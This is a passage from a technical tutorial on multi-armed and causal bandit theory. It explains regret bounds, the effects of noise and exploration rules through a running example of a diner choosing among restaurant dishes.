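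The agent can learn from any observed variables, even if they are not the direct causes of the reward, as long as actions affect the reward only through them. This condition would fail if the newcomer observed only which dish arrived and the chef took more care over the curry in a3 than over the curry in a4. Her good experiences with a3 would then make her overrate a4.

### When the agent does not know which variables matter

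An agent that does not know the direct causes could find them first and then run a bandit algorithm on them. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that this can be wasteful. In its example, many switches stay off unless something turns them on. The agent may set k of them in each round, and the reward is 1 if it turns on the right k switches and 0 otherwise. Turning on the right ones also turns on all the rest, so the agent can't tell which switches produce the reward while it is getting the reward. To find out, it has to try combinations that give no reward.

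On problems of this kind, if a method's chance of misidentifying the causes falls as fast as exp(−T^α), its regret must grow at least as fast as T^α. Trying all combinations equally often identifies the causes very reliably (α = 1), but regret grows in proportion to T.

Their alternative is to draw a random set of actions, large enough that it almost certainly includes one of the best, and run UCB on that set. Suppose there are eight variables with three values each, only one of them matters, and the agent can set all eight at once. Of the 6,561 possible actions, a third give the important variable its best value. For 10,000 rounds, their formula gives a set of about 14 random actions, and the chance that none of them gives the variable its best value is about 0.3%. When the agent can set every variable, this method has the same regret, up to logarithmic factors, as one that is given the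 causes from the start. In simulations with eight variables, versions of their algorithms that also reused observations across actions had less than a twentieth of the regret of the existing methods.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues note that their example is deliberately extreme. If the other switches sometimes changed by themselves, the agent would see that the reward stayed the same, and would learn about the causes while taking the best action. The result also depends on the agent being able to set variables directly. The newcomer can set only the dish's probabilities, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not extend to such cases.

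### When the agent can stop exploring

The bounds so far all grow with the number of rounds, T. Metelli and colleagues asked when regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the agent plays. For two actions with a gap of Δ and finitely many outcomes, this depends on whether each action can produce every outcome that the other can. If so, there are problems where every method has regret of at least 1/(32Δ), a constant. If not, this lower bound becomes log(Δ²T)/(8Δ), which grows with T.

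The newcomer's menu fails this test. A few disappointing plates of curry might lead her to settle on a1, which never brings curry, so she would never discover her mistake. Now suppose that one time in ten the kitchen sends out a random dish, whatever she ordered. Every order then has at least a one in thirty chance of bringing each dish. Even if she always chooses the order that looks best, she keeps learning about all three dishes and eventually corrects any mistake. Metelli and colleagues prove that this greedy rule, which they call Follow The Leader, has constant regret when every action gives some information about every other.

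However, the constant can be very large. For the careless kitchen, a4 alone contributes over 200,000 to their bound, because the accidental dishes are rare and the gap is small. They acknowledge that an ordinary bandit algorithm may have a better guarantee over any realistic horizon. OPTIMIST, a method that adds a bonus for actions the agent knows little about, has constant regret when the condition holds and logarithmic regret when it fails, so there is no need to choose an algorithm in advance.

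Metelli and colleagues compared these methods on a problem with five actions whose outcomes followed bell curves. Follow The Leader did badly when some actions gave no reliable information about others, and also in a case where the condition barely held. Ordinary UCB beat OPTIMIST where actions shared little information. Ordinary Thompson sampling, the method behind C-TS, ignored the outcomes but still did very well throughout, probably because it assumed the correct distribution of rewards. So an algorithm that uses the outcomes won't necessarily beat a good bandit algorithm that ignores them.

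### Actions with similar outcomes

If two actions nearly always lead to the same results, choosing the wrong one reduces the reward only slightly, and a good regret bound should reflect this. The bound for WIN-EXP doesn't, because it depends on the number of actions and outcomes but not on how similar the actions are. Eldowa and colleagues found a sharper bound for an older algorithm, EXP4, which has the same scores as WIN-EXP when the probabilities are fixed and the reward depends only on the outcome.

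Adding the same number to every score leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because the probabilities are rescaled anyway. Only the differences between scores matter, and these disappear when all actions have the same outcome probabilities. Eldowa and colleagues measure how much the actions differ by the *policy set capacity*,

C = the largest value, over all choices of π, of Σ π(a) · Σ (P(o|a) − P(o))² / P(o),

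where the first sum is over actions, the second is over outcomes, and P(o) is again the overall chance of o under π. (Strictly, C is the limit of such values, as no single π need reach it.) The capacity is 0 if all the actions are the same lottery, and it never exceeds the smaller of N − 1 and |O| − 1. Unless the horizon is very short, the regret of EXP4 is at most

2√(e · C · T · log N), where e ≈ 2.718.

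The newcomer's menu has a capacity of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for three dishes. Her orders are so different that this refinement hardly helps her.

It helps much more in the earlier family of examples, where the kitchen gets her order right with probability ε and otherwise sends a dish at random. The capacity is ε²(N − 1). With three dishes, it is 2 when ε = 1 and 0.5 when ε = 1/2, so halving ε halves the regret bound. She still sees each dish about as often and needs about as many tastings to find her favourite, but a wrong order adds half as much regret. Eldowa and colleagues prove that no method can do better than order ε√(NT) on such problems, so their bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor.

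EXP4 with a different schedule of step sizes has regret of order C · log T · log(NT) / Δ when utilities are fixed and the best action is better than every other by at least Δ. The same version still works if the utilities turn out to change.

### If the agent sees only the rating

All of these gains rely on outcome feedback. With linear feedback, the newcomer has a rating for each order but no record of the dish, so her estimates of the dishes' utilities are less precise. She can still work out the utility of curry from her ratings of a2 and a6, as before, but with high noise and 30 ratings of each order, the standard error is about 0.22. It would be 0.09 if she had 30 ratings of plates she knew to be curry.

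Linear feedback can still help when there are many actions and few outcomes. Eldowa and colleagues cite an algorithm for this case with regret of order √(|O| · T · log N), which is much less than √(NT) if N is large. However, the agent no longer benefits from similarity between actions.

In the inattentive kitchen with ε = 0.1, ordering curry is better than ordering soup by only 0.02, a tenth of the difference between the dishes. If the newcomer knows which dish she ate, she can estimate the difference between the dishes and multiply it by 0.1, which also multiplies the standard error by 0.1. After 30 tastings of each dish, the standard error is 0.013. If she has only her ratings, 30 for each order, she estimates the same gap with a standard error of at least 0.13. She would need about a hundred times as many ratings to reach the same precision.

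Eldowa and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Under linear feedback with bell-curve noise, for this family of N actions, every method has regret of at least (σ/8) · √(NT) on some problem, provided T is at least σ²N/ε². The limit doesn't contain ε, so making the actions more alike doesn't lower it, but the agent has to play longer before it applies. With three dishes, high noise and ε = 0.1, the limit applies after 75 lunches. With outcome feedback, regret on the same family is of order ε√(NT) up to a logarithmic factor, so making the actions more alike can reduce it as far as one likes.

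### Tasks with several steps

The same reasoning extends to tasks where the agent makes a series of decisions. The action is then a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, as with the robot controllers earlier. The outcome is the sequence of events that follows, called a *trajectory*. There are so many possible trajectories that an agent may never see the same one twice, which makes keeping an average for each one useless.

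Metelli and colleagues reweight past results instead. To estimate the value of a policy, they multiply the reward of every trajectory seen so far by

(its probability under that policy) / (its average probability under the policies the agent actually used),

and take the average. A trajectory counts for more if the policy in question would have produced it more often. The newcomer can do the same with her lunches. Suppose she has ordered a1 ten times and a3 ten times, and has had 8 curries, 10 soups and 2 salads. To estimate a4 she gives each curry a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, each soup 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each salad 0. If her ratings match her true utilities, the result is (8 × 0.625 × 0.8 + 10 × 1.5 × 0.6)/20 = 0.65, the correct value of an order she has never placed.

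This method works even if the agent does not know how the world responds to its moves. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for each move and the world's probabilities for each response. The world's probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel when the agent divides the trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under another.

The weights vary widely in long tasks because the agent multiplies together one ratio per step. If one policy makes each observed move with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, their product is about 6 after 10 steps and about 9,000 after 50. A few trajectories then dominate the estimate. Metelli and colleagues reduce this problem by capping the weights, which biases the estimate downwards.

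An agent that does know the dynamics can avoid these weights if the reward adds up over steps. Say the newcomer plans a week of lunches. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of dishes and a vast number of policies, such as "order a3 until a salad arrives, then switch to a1". But if the value of a week is the sum of the values of its lunches, she still has only three utilities to learn. For any policy, she can calculate the expected number of each dish, multiply it by her estimate of that dish's utility, and add the results. Ordering a3 every day brings 5.6 curries and 1.4 salads on average, worth 4.9 in total.

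*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) applies this idea to agents with a behaviour model trained in advance. The model supplies policies and predicts how much of each of d known features of the situation a policy will produce. The reward is a weighted sum of these features plus noise, and the weights are unknown. The agent estimates the weights from the reward it sees at each step, and chooses its policy using an optimistic estimate. If it changes its policy only between attempts at the task, its regret after n attempts is of order d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how many trajectories are possible.

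The features must capture everything that affects the reward. If a third curry in one week is worth less to the newcomer than the first, the number of curries no longer determines what the week is worth. She could count third and later curries as a separate dish, which would give her four utilities to learn.

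## How noise changes the regret that can be achieved

Most of the regret bounds so far grow with the horizon, and noise is the main reason. If the newcomer's ratings were exact (σ = 0) and she could order each dish by name, she could try each dish once, learn its utility, and order the best one from then on. One soup would add 0.2 to her regret and one salad 0.5, so her total regret would be at most 0.7, however many lunches she stays for. With noise, she has to keep going back to dishes that look worse, so her regret keeps growing.

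### Exact feedback

When feedback is exact, an agent can try each of the n outcomes once and then keep choosing the best, so its regret is at most the sum of the gaps, however long the horizon. No policy can do much better on every problem. If one outcome is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the agent has no information about which is which, it will try (n − 1)/2 worthless outcomes on average before it finds the good one, so its expected regret still grows with n.

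The agent can learn the utilities without seeing the outcomes separately. Suppose the newcomer gets an exact signal of each order's expected utility, which is linear feedback without error. (Her notebook wouldn't give her this even with σ = 0, because the dish that arrives still varies.) She could work out all three utilities from a1, a2 and a6, as before, and trying each once would add 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.65 to her regret. This works because the three orders are *linearly independent*, meaning that no order's list of probabilities is a weighted sum of the others'. In general, exact signals for d linearly independent actions determine d unknown utilities.

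*Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits* (He and Gu, 2025) shows that the same idea works if the menu changes every day. If today's menu has an order whose value the agent can't calculate from the orders it has already tried, it tries that order. Otherwise it calculates the value of everything on the menu and takes the best. Each such trial adds an order that is linearly independent of those already tried, so there can be at most d of them. If no single mistake adds more than 1 to the regret, the total never exceeds d.

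### A continuum of outcomes

An agent can't try every outcome once if there are infinitely many. Say the newcomer can ask for any amount of chilli in her curry, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact ratings help her only if similar amounts have similar utilities.

The simplest assumption of this kind is a limit L on how steeply utility can rise or fall along the scale. Ozaki and Liu (2026), in *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits*, analyse a classical method for an agent that knows L. If amount x has utility u(x), no amount y can have utility above u(x) + L·|x − y|. Each rating therefore gives an upper bound on the utility of every amount, and the agent next tries the amount whose lowest upper bound is highest.

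With exact feedback, the regret of this method is at most 2L for any horizon, because two bad choices must lie far apart. Suppose the newcomer tried x and later y. She chose y because its ceiling was at least as high as the ceiling at the best amount, so the ceiling at y was at least the best utility. But her rating of x had already limited the ceiling at y to u(x) + L·|x − y|, so the gap at x is at most L·|x − y|. The gap at y can exceed the gap at x by at most L·|x − y|, so the two gaps add up to at most 3L·|x − y|.

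We can list the amounts she tried and the best amount in order along the scale, then add up this inequality over each pair of neighbours. The distances sum to at most 1, so the total is at most 3L. This total counts every gap twice except the two at the ends, which it counts once. Those two gaps add up to at most L, so twice the regret is at most 3L + L = 4L, and the regret is at most 2L.

This argument fails when there are two continuous settings, such as chilli and salt. A peak of height h may be as narrow as h/L, so it could be in any of about (L/h)² separate places in a square. After T exact ratings, a peak of height L/√T could still be undetected, and missing it in every round would add about L√T to the regret. Ozaki and Liu prove that the lowest possible regret with m settings is of order L · T^((m−1)/m). When m ≥ 2, this grows with the horizon even without noise.

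Stronger smoothness assumptions rule out narrow peaks. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that provides a best guess μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the utility of every setting x, tried or untried. Its *kernel* specifies how closely the utilities of two settings are related. The algorithm GP-UCB chooses the setting with the highest μ(x) + B · s(x), where B is a known limit on how complicated the utility function is. With exact feedback, the true utility always lies within B · s(x) of the guess. If x* is the best setting and the agent chose x, then

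u(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + B · s(x*) ≤ μ(x) + B · s(x) ≤ u(x) + 2B · s(x).

Total regret is therefore at most 2B times the sum of the standard deviations at the chosen settings. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) proved that this sum stays below a fixed limit if the function is smooth enough. This gave the first constant bound on regret for this problem. Shortly before, *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2025) had obtained a bound of order log T with a different algorithm.

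For the squared exponential kernel, which describes extremely smooth functions, regret is constant for any number of settings m. For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν controls smoothness, regret is constant only if ν > m. The bound is of order log² T when ν = m and grows roughly like T^((m−ν)/m) when ν < m. A moderately smooth function can therefore be easy to optimise over one or two settings but hard over five.

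Simulations in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2026) agree with this. They used three settings with ten values each, or 1,000 combinations. With exact feedback and the squared exponential kernel, regret levelled off after around 100 iterations, long before the agent could have tried every combination. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5, which is less than the number of settings, regret kept growing.

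These constants depend on the kernel, B and the size of the range. The agent must know the kernel and B in advance, but someone who has never eaten chilli may not know how abruptly her enjoyment changes with the amount.

### Why noise forces repetition

Even with low noise, she would rate a single taste of the soup above a single taste of the curry about 8% of the time. If the newcomer tried each dish once and settled on whichever she rated higher, she would therefore expect to lose about 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 per lunch, or 16 over 1,000 lunches. To avoid this she must taste the soup again, and she needs to be more certain of her choice the longer she stays.

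We can work out how often she must go back by comparing her with an imaginary twin whose tastes are slightly different. Suppose there are only two dishes, and she values curry at 0.8 and soup at 0.6, so Δ = 0.2. Her twin also values curry at 0.8, but values soup at just over 0.8 and should order it every day. The newcomer doesn't know which of the two she is, so her method must work for both.

1. Only the soup ratings can tell them apart. If the noise follows a bell curve, each soup the newcomer eats gives her, on average, evidence of Δ²/(2σ²) that she is not the twin. This quantity is the average logarithm of how much likelier her rating is under her own tastes than under the twin's, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.
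2. After N soups, the evidence adds up to N · Δ²/(2σ²). The twin would get ratings this discouraging with a probability of roughly exp(−N · Δ²/(2σ²)).
3. If the twin gave up on soup because of such ratings, she would lose a little at almost every one of her T lunches. To keep her expected regret from growing in proportion to T or nearly so, the probability of this mistake has to fall roughly as fast as 1/T.
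4. Setting exp(−N · Δ²/(2σ²)) equal to 1/T gives N = 2σ² · log T / Δ², with natural logarithms.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, make this argument exact with a single inequality. Let p be the expected share of lunches at which the newcomer orders soup, and q the same share for the twin. For any method,

E[N] · Δ²/(2σ²) ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

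A good method brings p close to 0 and q close to 1. The twin's regret is proportional to T · (1 − q), so for it to grow more slowly than any power of T, 1 − q must shrink almost as fast as 1/T. The right-hand side is then close to log T, which gives the same number of soups as before.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the original version of this result in 1985. For bell-curve noise with the same σ for every outcome, the *Lai–Robbins bound* is that, as T grows,

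The regret R(T), divided by log T, is at least the sum of 2σ²/Δ(o) over all outcomes o that are not the best, up to an error that vanishes as T grows.

Each term is the number of trials the outcome needs, 2σ² · log T / Δ², times the loss Δ from each trial. A smaller gap reduces the loss per trial but increases the number of trials by a larger factor, so the term grows. The bound applies only to methods whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T for all possible tastes. Without this condition it would be false, because someone who always orders curry has no regret if curry happens to be best. Several algorithms attain the bound for large T, so the constant can't be raised.

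### The newcomer's bill

In the direct version, with high noise (σ = 0.5), the Lai–Robbins constant is

2 × 0.25/0.2 + 2 × 0.25/0.5 = 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.

With low noise (σ = 0.1), the constant is 0.14. With high noise (σ = 0.5), it is 25 times as large, because it is proportional to the variance. Over 1,000 lunches, the leading term of the regret is about 1 with low noise and about 24 with high noise. The high-noise figure corresponds to choosing soup about 86 times and salad about 14 times.

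These numbers are an asymptotic guide and may not hold at a given horizon. The table compares the leading terms with the most the newcomer could lose, which would happen if she ate salad every day.

| Lunches | Low noise, 0.14 · log T | High noise, 3.5 · log T | Salad every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 16.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 48.4 | 500,000 |

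At ten lunches, the high-noise figure is larger than the worst possible regret, so it can't be a lower bound there. The low-noise figure is too low. Trying each dish once already adds 0.7 to the regret, but the formula stays below this until about the 150th lunch. Even over 1,000 lunches, it allows for ordering the salad only about 0.5 times on average.

Garivier and colleagues distinguish three phases. At first the agent can't tell the options apart, so it chooses them about equally often and its regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. In a transition phase, the differences begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the agent is becoming more confident of what it already knows. They warn that the agent may never reach this last phase in applications, especially with many options.

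In one simulation, an agent used Thompson sampling to choose among six options that paid off between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Its average regret over 500 runs stayed well below the Lai–Robbins lower bound at every horizon T shown. Regret can fall below the bound because the bound ignores terms that grow more slowly than log T, and those terms can be large.

The problem is even clearer in the lottery version. Suppose the newcomer sees which dish arrives. Her best order, a3, sometimes brings curry and sometimes salad, so she learns about both without giving anything up, but it never brings soup. If soup were worth more than about 0.667 instead of 0.60, a4 would be the best order, so she has to rule this out.

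By the same reasoning as before, this takes 2σ² · log T / 0.0667² plates of soup. She gets soup with the least regret by ordering a4, which loses 0.05 per order and brings soup three times in four, so each plate adds about 0.067 to her regret. With high noise, the leading term is 7.5 · log T, compared with 21.7 · log T for six unrelated arms with the same gaps and noise, so knowing the menu cuts the constant by about two thirds. But at 1,000 lunches the formula gives about 1,036 orders of a4. She hasn't reached the logarithmic phase by then, so the bound is of no use to her. With low noise, the formula gives about 41 orders and a regret of 2, which is more realistic.

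Regret doesn't have to grow even logarithmically if the agent knows certain things in advance. If the newcomer knew that no dish could be worth more than 0.8, the twin who likes soup better than curry couldn't exist, and the argument would no longer show that she has to keep going back to the soup. Garivier and colleagues note that regret can stay bounded despite noise if the agent knows the value of the best option, even if it doesn't know which option that is. The logarithmic bound also fails in the careless kitchen, where even the best order gives information about every dish.

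### The hardest tastes for a given horizon

The Lai–Robbins bound describes regret for one fixed set of tastes. A different limit applies to guarantees that cover all tastes over a fixed horizon T. With n outcomes and noise level σ, every method has regret of at least order σ√(nT) for some set of tastes, provided T is reasonably large.

Preferences are hardest to learn when the gaps between outcomes are just too small to detect. If the agent divides its T rounds equally among n outcomes, it tries each one T/n times, and the standard error of each average is σ√(n/T). If one outcome is better than the rest by about this much, the agent can't reliably find it, so it often chooses wrong and loses about σ√(n/T) each time. Over T rounds, its regret is about σ√(n/T) × T = σ√(nT). Regret would be lower if the gap were much larger, because the agent would notice it early, or much smaller, because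 each wrong choice would lose less.

With three dishes, high noise and 1,000 lunches, the hardest gap is about 0.03 and σ√(nT) is about 27. The proven limit is σ√(nT) times a constant much smaller than 1. For ratings between 0 and 1, Garivier and colleagues state the limit as (1/20) · √(nT), or T/20 if that is smaller, which gives 2.7 here. Their derivation uses ratings of 0 or 1 with nearly equal chances, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5. For bell-curve noise, the limit is proportional to σ because measuring utility in units of σ turns every problem into one with σ = 1.

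Regret can be of order log T if tastes stay the same while T grows, because every gap eventually becomes easy to detect. It can be of order √T if someone first fixes T and then picks the tastes that are hardest for that T. With two dishes, high noise and 1,000 lunches, the Lai–Robbins term for a gap of 0.2 is about 17. With a gap of 0.01, the newcomer would lose at most 10 even if she chose the worse dish every day. She can lose more when the gap is between these two. At a gap of 0.06, the Lai–Robbins term is about 58, and she would lose 60 by choosing the worse dish every day.

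This also explains why a fivefold reduction in noise makes the Lai–Robbins constant 25 times smaller but the worst-case limit only five times smaller. With fixed tastes, less noise means fewer trials, each adding the same regret. In the worst case, the hardest gap shrinks along with the noise, so the newcomer struggles with finer distinctions.

### Noise on a continuous scale

The worst-case limit also shows how noise affects regret when the newcomer chooses her own amount of chilli. She can divide the scale into K equal parts and treat each as an arm. Ignoring constant factors, her regret is then σ√(KT) from noise, plus LT/K because the best amount may lie within a part. More parts raise the first term and lower the second. The two are equal when K = (L²T/σ²)^(1/3), and each is then (Lσ²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

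Ozaki and Liu prove that no method can achieve regret of a lower order than this. Their algorithm, which requires L and σ as inputs, comes within a logarithmic factor of it by extending each rating's uncertainty to nearby amounts. With L = 1 and 1,000 lunches, the expression is about 22 at low noise and 63 at high noise. With exact ratings, the newcomer's regret was at most 2.

Smoothness doesn't prevent this growth. Ma and Scarlett (2026) show in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* that under noise, worst-case regret is at least of order √(T · γ_T / log T) for every non-constant continuous kernel, where γ_T is the most information that T noisy ratings can provide about the function. They construct functions with peaks of height about σ√(D/T), just low enough to be hard to distinguish from the noise. Here D is the effective number of independent directions in which the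 function can vary, and it corresponds to n in the case of separate outcomes.

The table shows how worst-case regret grows with two continuous settings, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about utility | Exact feedback | Noisy feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope | T^0.50 | T^0.75 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5 | T^0.25 | T^0.70 |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | constant | T^0.64 |
| Squared exponential | constant | T^0.50 |

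Regret is constant for smooth enough functions when feedback is exact, but any fixed amount of noise makes worst-case regret eventually grow at least as fast as √T, even for the smoothest functions in the table.

### Bounds that cover both cases

The results so far treat exact and noisy feedback separately, but real feedback may be close to exact, or more reliable on some days than on others. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of the noise in round t. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called SAVE, for problems where the value of an action is a weighted sum of d unknown numbers. The newcomer's lotteries have this form, with d = 3. Up to logarithmic factors, SAVE has regret of at most order

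d · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_T²) + d.

If every σ_t is zero, only the second term, d, remains, as in the exact case. If every σ_t equals σ, the first term is dσ√T. The two terms are equal when the variances add up to 1, which takes 100 lunches with low noise and four with high noise. Leaving constants aside, low noise hardly matters for the first 100 lunches but dominates after that.

The bound is also lower when feedback is less noisy on some days. Suppose the newcomer is in a hurry at 100 of her 1,000 lunches, when σ_t = 0.5, and relaxed at the rest, when σ_t = 0.1. The variances add up to 34, whose square root is about 5.8. An analysis that assumed the worst noise every day would use √250, or about 15.8.

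SAVE doesn't require any of the variances as input. It estimates their total by comparing each reward with what its current estimates would have predicted. It assumes only that the noise in a reward never exceeds some limit R, which is a constant in the bound above. Earlier algorithms either had to be given each round's variance afterwards or took an impractical amount of computation when d was large. Algorithms that ignore the variance have a regret guarantee of order d√T even when there is no noise.

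Similar results hold for related problems. For Gaussian processes, Iwazaki and Takeno give regret bounds that depend on the sum of the variances. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Parameter Noise* (2026) covers the case where the unknown utilities fluctuate from round to round, like the hungry diner's enjoyment. For a finite set of K actions, its regret bound is of order d² + √(d · T · log K · σ²_max), ignoring other logarithmic factors, where σ²_max is the largest variance of any action's reward. This bound holds whether or not the learner knows the variances.

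Reducing noise doesn't always help much, however. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, consider problems where the best action depends on the context and the values need not be weighted sums. In their example, one safe dish is worth 0.5 every day. The other dishes are worth nothing, except that one of them is worth 1 on one kind of day. Even with exact ratings, the only way to find this exception is to try each dish on each kind of day. The regret from this search depends on the number of combinations and doesn't shrink with the noise. If there are enough combinations, total regret is of order √(AT) with A dishes, the same as with substantial noise.

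### When total variance is the right measure

If the menu can change from day to day, SAVE is close to the best possible. He and Gu prove that, for any sequence of variances that adds up to at least 1 + 384d², there is a problem on which every method has regret of at least order

d · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_T²) / log T.

This is true even if the agent knows the sequence of variances from the beginning. But the condition is hard to meet. With three dishes, the total must reach 3,457, which takes almost 14,000 lunches at σ = 0.5.

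Their proof sorts the rounds into groups with similar noise and gives each group its own actions and unknown numbers. The newcomer would face such a problem if the restaurant served one set of dishes on quiet days, when she rates them reliably, and a completely different set on busy days, when she doesn't. She could then learn nothing about the busy-day dishes from her reliable ratings.

He and Gu also consider variances that depend on what has happened so far. If someone sets each round's variance before seeing the menu and announces it to the agent, a slightly weaker bound still holds with high probability. If they see the menu first, they can help the agent by removing the noise whenever it needs to learn something new. Regret can then stay below d even if at least half the rounds have a variance of 1.

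The same thing can happen by luck when the menu is fixed. If the first three lunches are free of noise, the newcomer can order a1, a2 and a6, calculate the utility of every dish, and make no mistakes after that. Noise in her later ratings then doesn't affect her regret, even if it makes the total variance very large.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier*, find a better measure for fixed action sets. They add up the precisions, 1/σ_t², instead of the variances. For example, suppose the newcomer has rated curry 1,000 times, half of them with σ_t = 0.5 and half with σ_t = 0.1. The plain average of her ratings has a standard error of √130/1,000, or about 0.011. If she knows which ratings are unreliable and weights each one by its precision, the standard error falls to 1/√52,000, or about 0.004, so the unreliable ratings do little harm.

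For d unknown numbers, their algorithm VAEE recommends an action whose expected gap is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

d / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_T²),

except that the sum leaves out a number of the most precise rounds, roughly proportional to d. The exception is necessary because a single perfect rating would make the sum infinite, yet one rating can't reveal d numbers. A lower bound of the same form, with the full sum and a factor of 3/16, shows that the result is nearly the best possible. If every round has the same σ, the precisions offer no advantage, since the expression is then just dσ/√T.

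VAEE requires more knowledge than SAVE. The agent must find out each round's noise variance after acting, and must know the smallest and largest values that variance can take. Zhao, Jin and colleagues leave unknown variances to future work. The newcomer might meet the first requirement by noting how rushed she was at each lunch, but she would still have to turn that into a number.

The guarantee is also for *simple regret*, the expected gap of the one action the agent recommends at the end, and not for cumulative regret, which adds up the gaps from every round. This suits someone who samples the menu for a month before choosing a dish for a wedding. For someone who cares about every lunch, the timing of the reliable ratings matters. If a fixed share of the rounds at the start have a variance of T^(−1/3) and the rest have a variance of 1, the method's cumulative regret is of order d · T^(1/3),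 compared with d√T for an earlier algorithm that knows the variances. If the noise fades quickly from the first round on, both have regret of order d. If the reliable ratings come only at the end of the newcomer's stay, they improve her final recommendation but don't reduce the regret from the lunches she has already eaten.

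## Choosing an exploration rule for noisy feedback

Lower bounds on regret show roughly how often an agent must go back to outcomes that look worse, but not when. The agent also needs an *exploration rule*, which picks the next option based on the feedback so far. All the rules below use a count and an average for each option, but they differ in how much uncertainty they allow for.

### Greedy choice

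1. Try each option once.
2. From then on, choose the option with the highest average feedback so far.

Suppose the newcomer's first curry is overcooked and she rates it 0.2, while she rates her first soup at its true value of 0.6. She now orders soup every day, and her estimate of curry stays at 0.2 because she no longer tries it. She would go back to curry only if her average for soup fell below 0.2. With high noise (σ = 0.5) and only these two dishes on the menu, there is about an 89% chance that her average for soup never falls that low.

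An unluckily low rating does more harm than an unluckily high one. If she overrates the soup, she orders it more often and the new ratings bring the average down. But if she underrates the curry, she stops ordering it and gets no new ratings to correct the error.

Averaged over all possible first ratings, the chance that she never orders a second curry is about 19% with high noise and 0.8% with low noise (σ = 0.1). When this happens, she loses 0.2 at almost every lunch. With high noise, her expected regret is therefore at least 37 over 1,000 lunches, and it grows in proportion to the length of her stay.

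Trying each option several times at the start makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) considers two options that pay 0 or 1, and a rule that values them only by their past rewards. If the agent starts with k trials of each, its regret over n rounds is at least

0.5 · (1 − μ₁)^k · Δ · (n − k),

where μ₁ is the better option's chance of paying off. With μ₁ = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, this is 0.02 per round for k = 1 and about 0.00003 for k = 5.

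*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows exactly when greedy choice avoids the trap. It succeeds if knowing the expected reward of a worse option is always enough to show that the option isn't the best. Otherwise, its regret grows in proportion to T. The newcomer can't tell from learning that soup is worth 0.6 whether curry is worth 0.4 or 0.8, so greedy choice fails. If she knew beforehand that the best dish was worth 0.8, she would know to keep looking after learning that soup was worth 0.6. But any reasonable algorithm does well on the problems where greedy choice succeeds, so its success there is a weak argument for using it.

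Greedy choice is easier to defend when the agent has a great many options. In a city with hundreds of good restaurants, someone who gives up on one after a bad meal loses little, because others are nearly as good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports that greedy choice did very well in simulations with many options, especially when the agent first narrowed the list to a random sample of about T^(2/3) options. The proven guarantees are weaker than the simulation results.

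### Explore-then-commit

1. Try each option n times.
2. Choose the option with the highest average for all the remaining rounds.

The difficulty is choosing n. After n plates of each dish, the difference between the newcomer's averages for curry and soup has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre 5% of the time, so she will rank the two dishes wrongly 5% of the time if 0.2 = 1.645 · σ√(2/n), or

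n = 2 · (1.645 · σ/0.2)².

This gives 34 plates of each dish with high noise and 2 with low noise. One plate of each of the three dishes adds 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 to her regret, so these plates add 23.8 in total with high noise and 1.4 with low noise.

If she stays for 1,000 lunches with high noise, the 5% risk of committing to soup adds about 0.05 × 0.2 × 898 ≈ 9, which brings the total regret to about 33. This is close to the rule's minimum of about 32, which it reaches with about 28 plates. If she stays for only 100 lunches, she will leave before finishing the 102 trials, having done no better than ordering at random.

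These calculations use the gap of 0.2, which she doesn't know, and the rule does much worse if she has to choose n from the horizon alone. Slivkins shows that each exploratory round can add up to 1 to her regret, and each later round can add about √(log T/n) if she commits to the wrong option. Balancing the two gives n of order T^(2/3) and regret of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3) for K options. The best rules have worst-case regret of order √(KT). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

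Explore-then-commit is still useful when the agent has to plan its trials in advance. Its main weakness is that it tries bad options as often as good ones. With high noise, the newcomer loses 23.8 by exploring, and 17 of that comes from salad, which she could have ruled out much sooner.

### Epsilon-greedy

1. With probability ε, choose an option at random.
2. Otherwise, choose the option with the highest average so far.

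This rule spreads exploration over the whole stay. It can't get stuck permanently because every option keeps getting new trials, which also helps if a recipe changes. But with a fixed ε, the losses from exploration never stop. The newcomer loses 0.23 on average when she picks a random dish, so with ε = 0.1 she loses about 23 over 1,000 lunches and another 23 over the next 1,000. Any mistakes she makes when she isn't exploring add to these losses.

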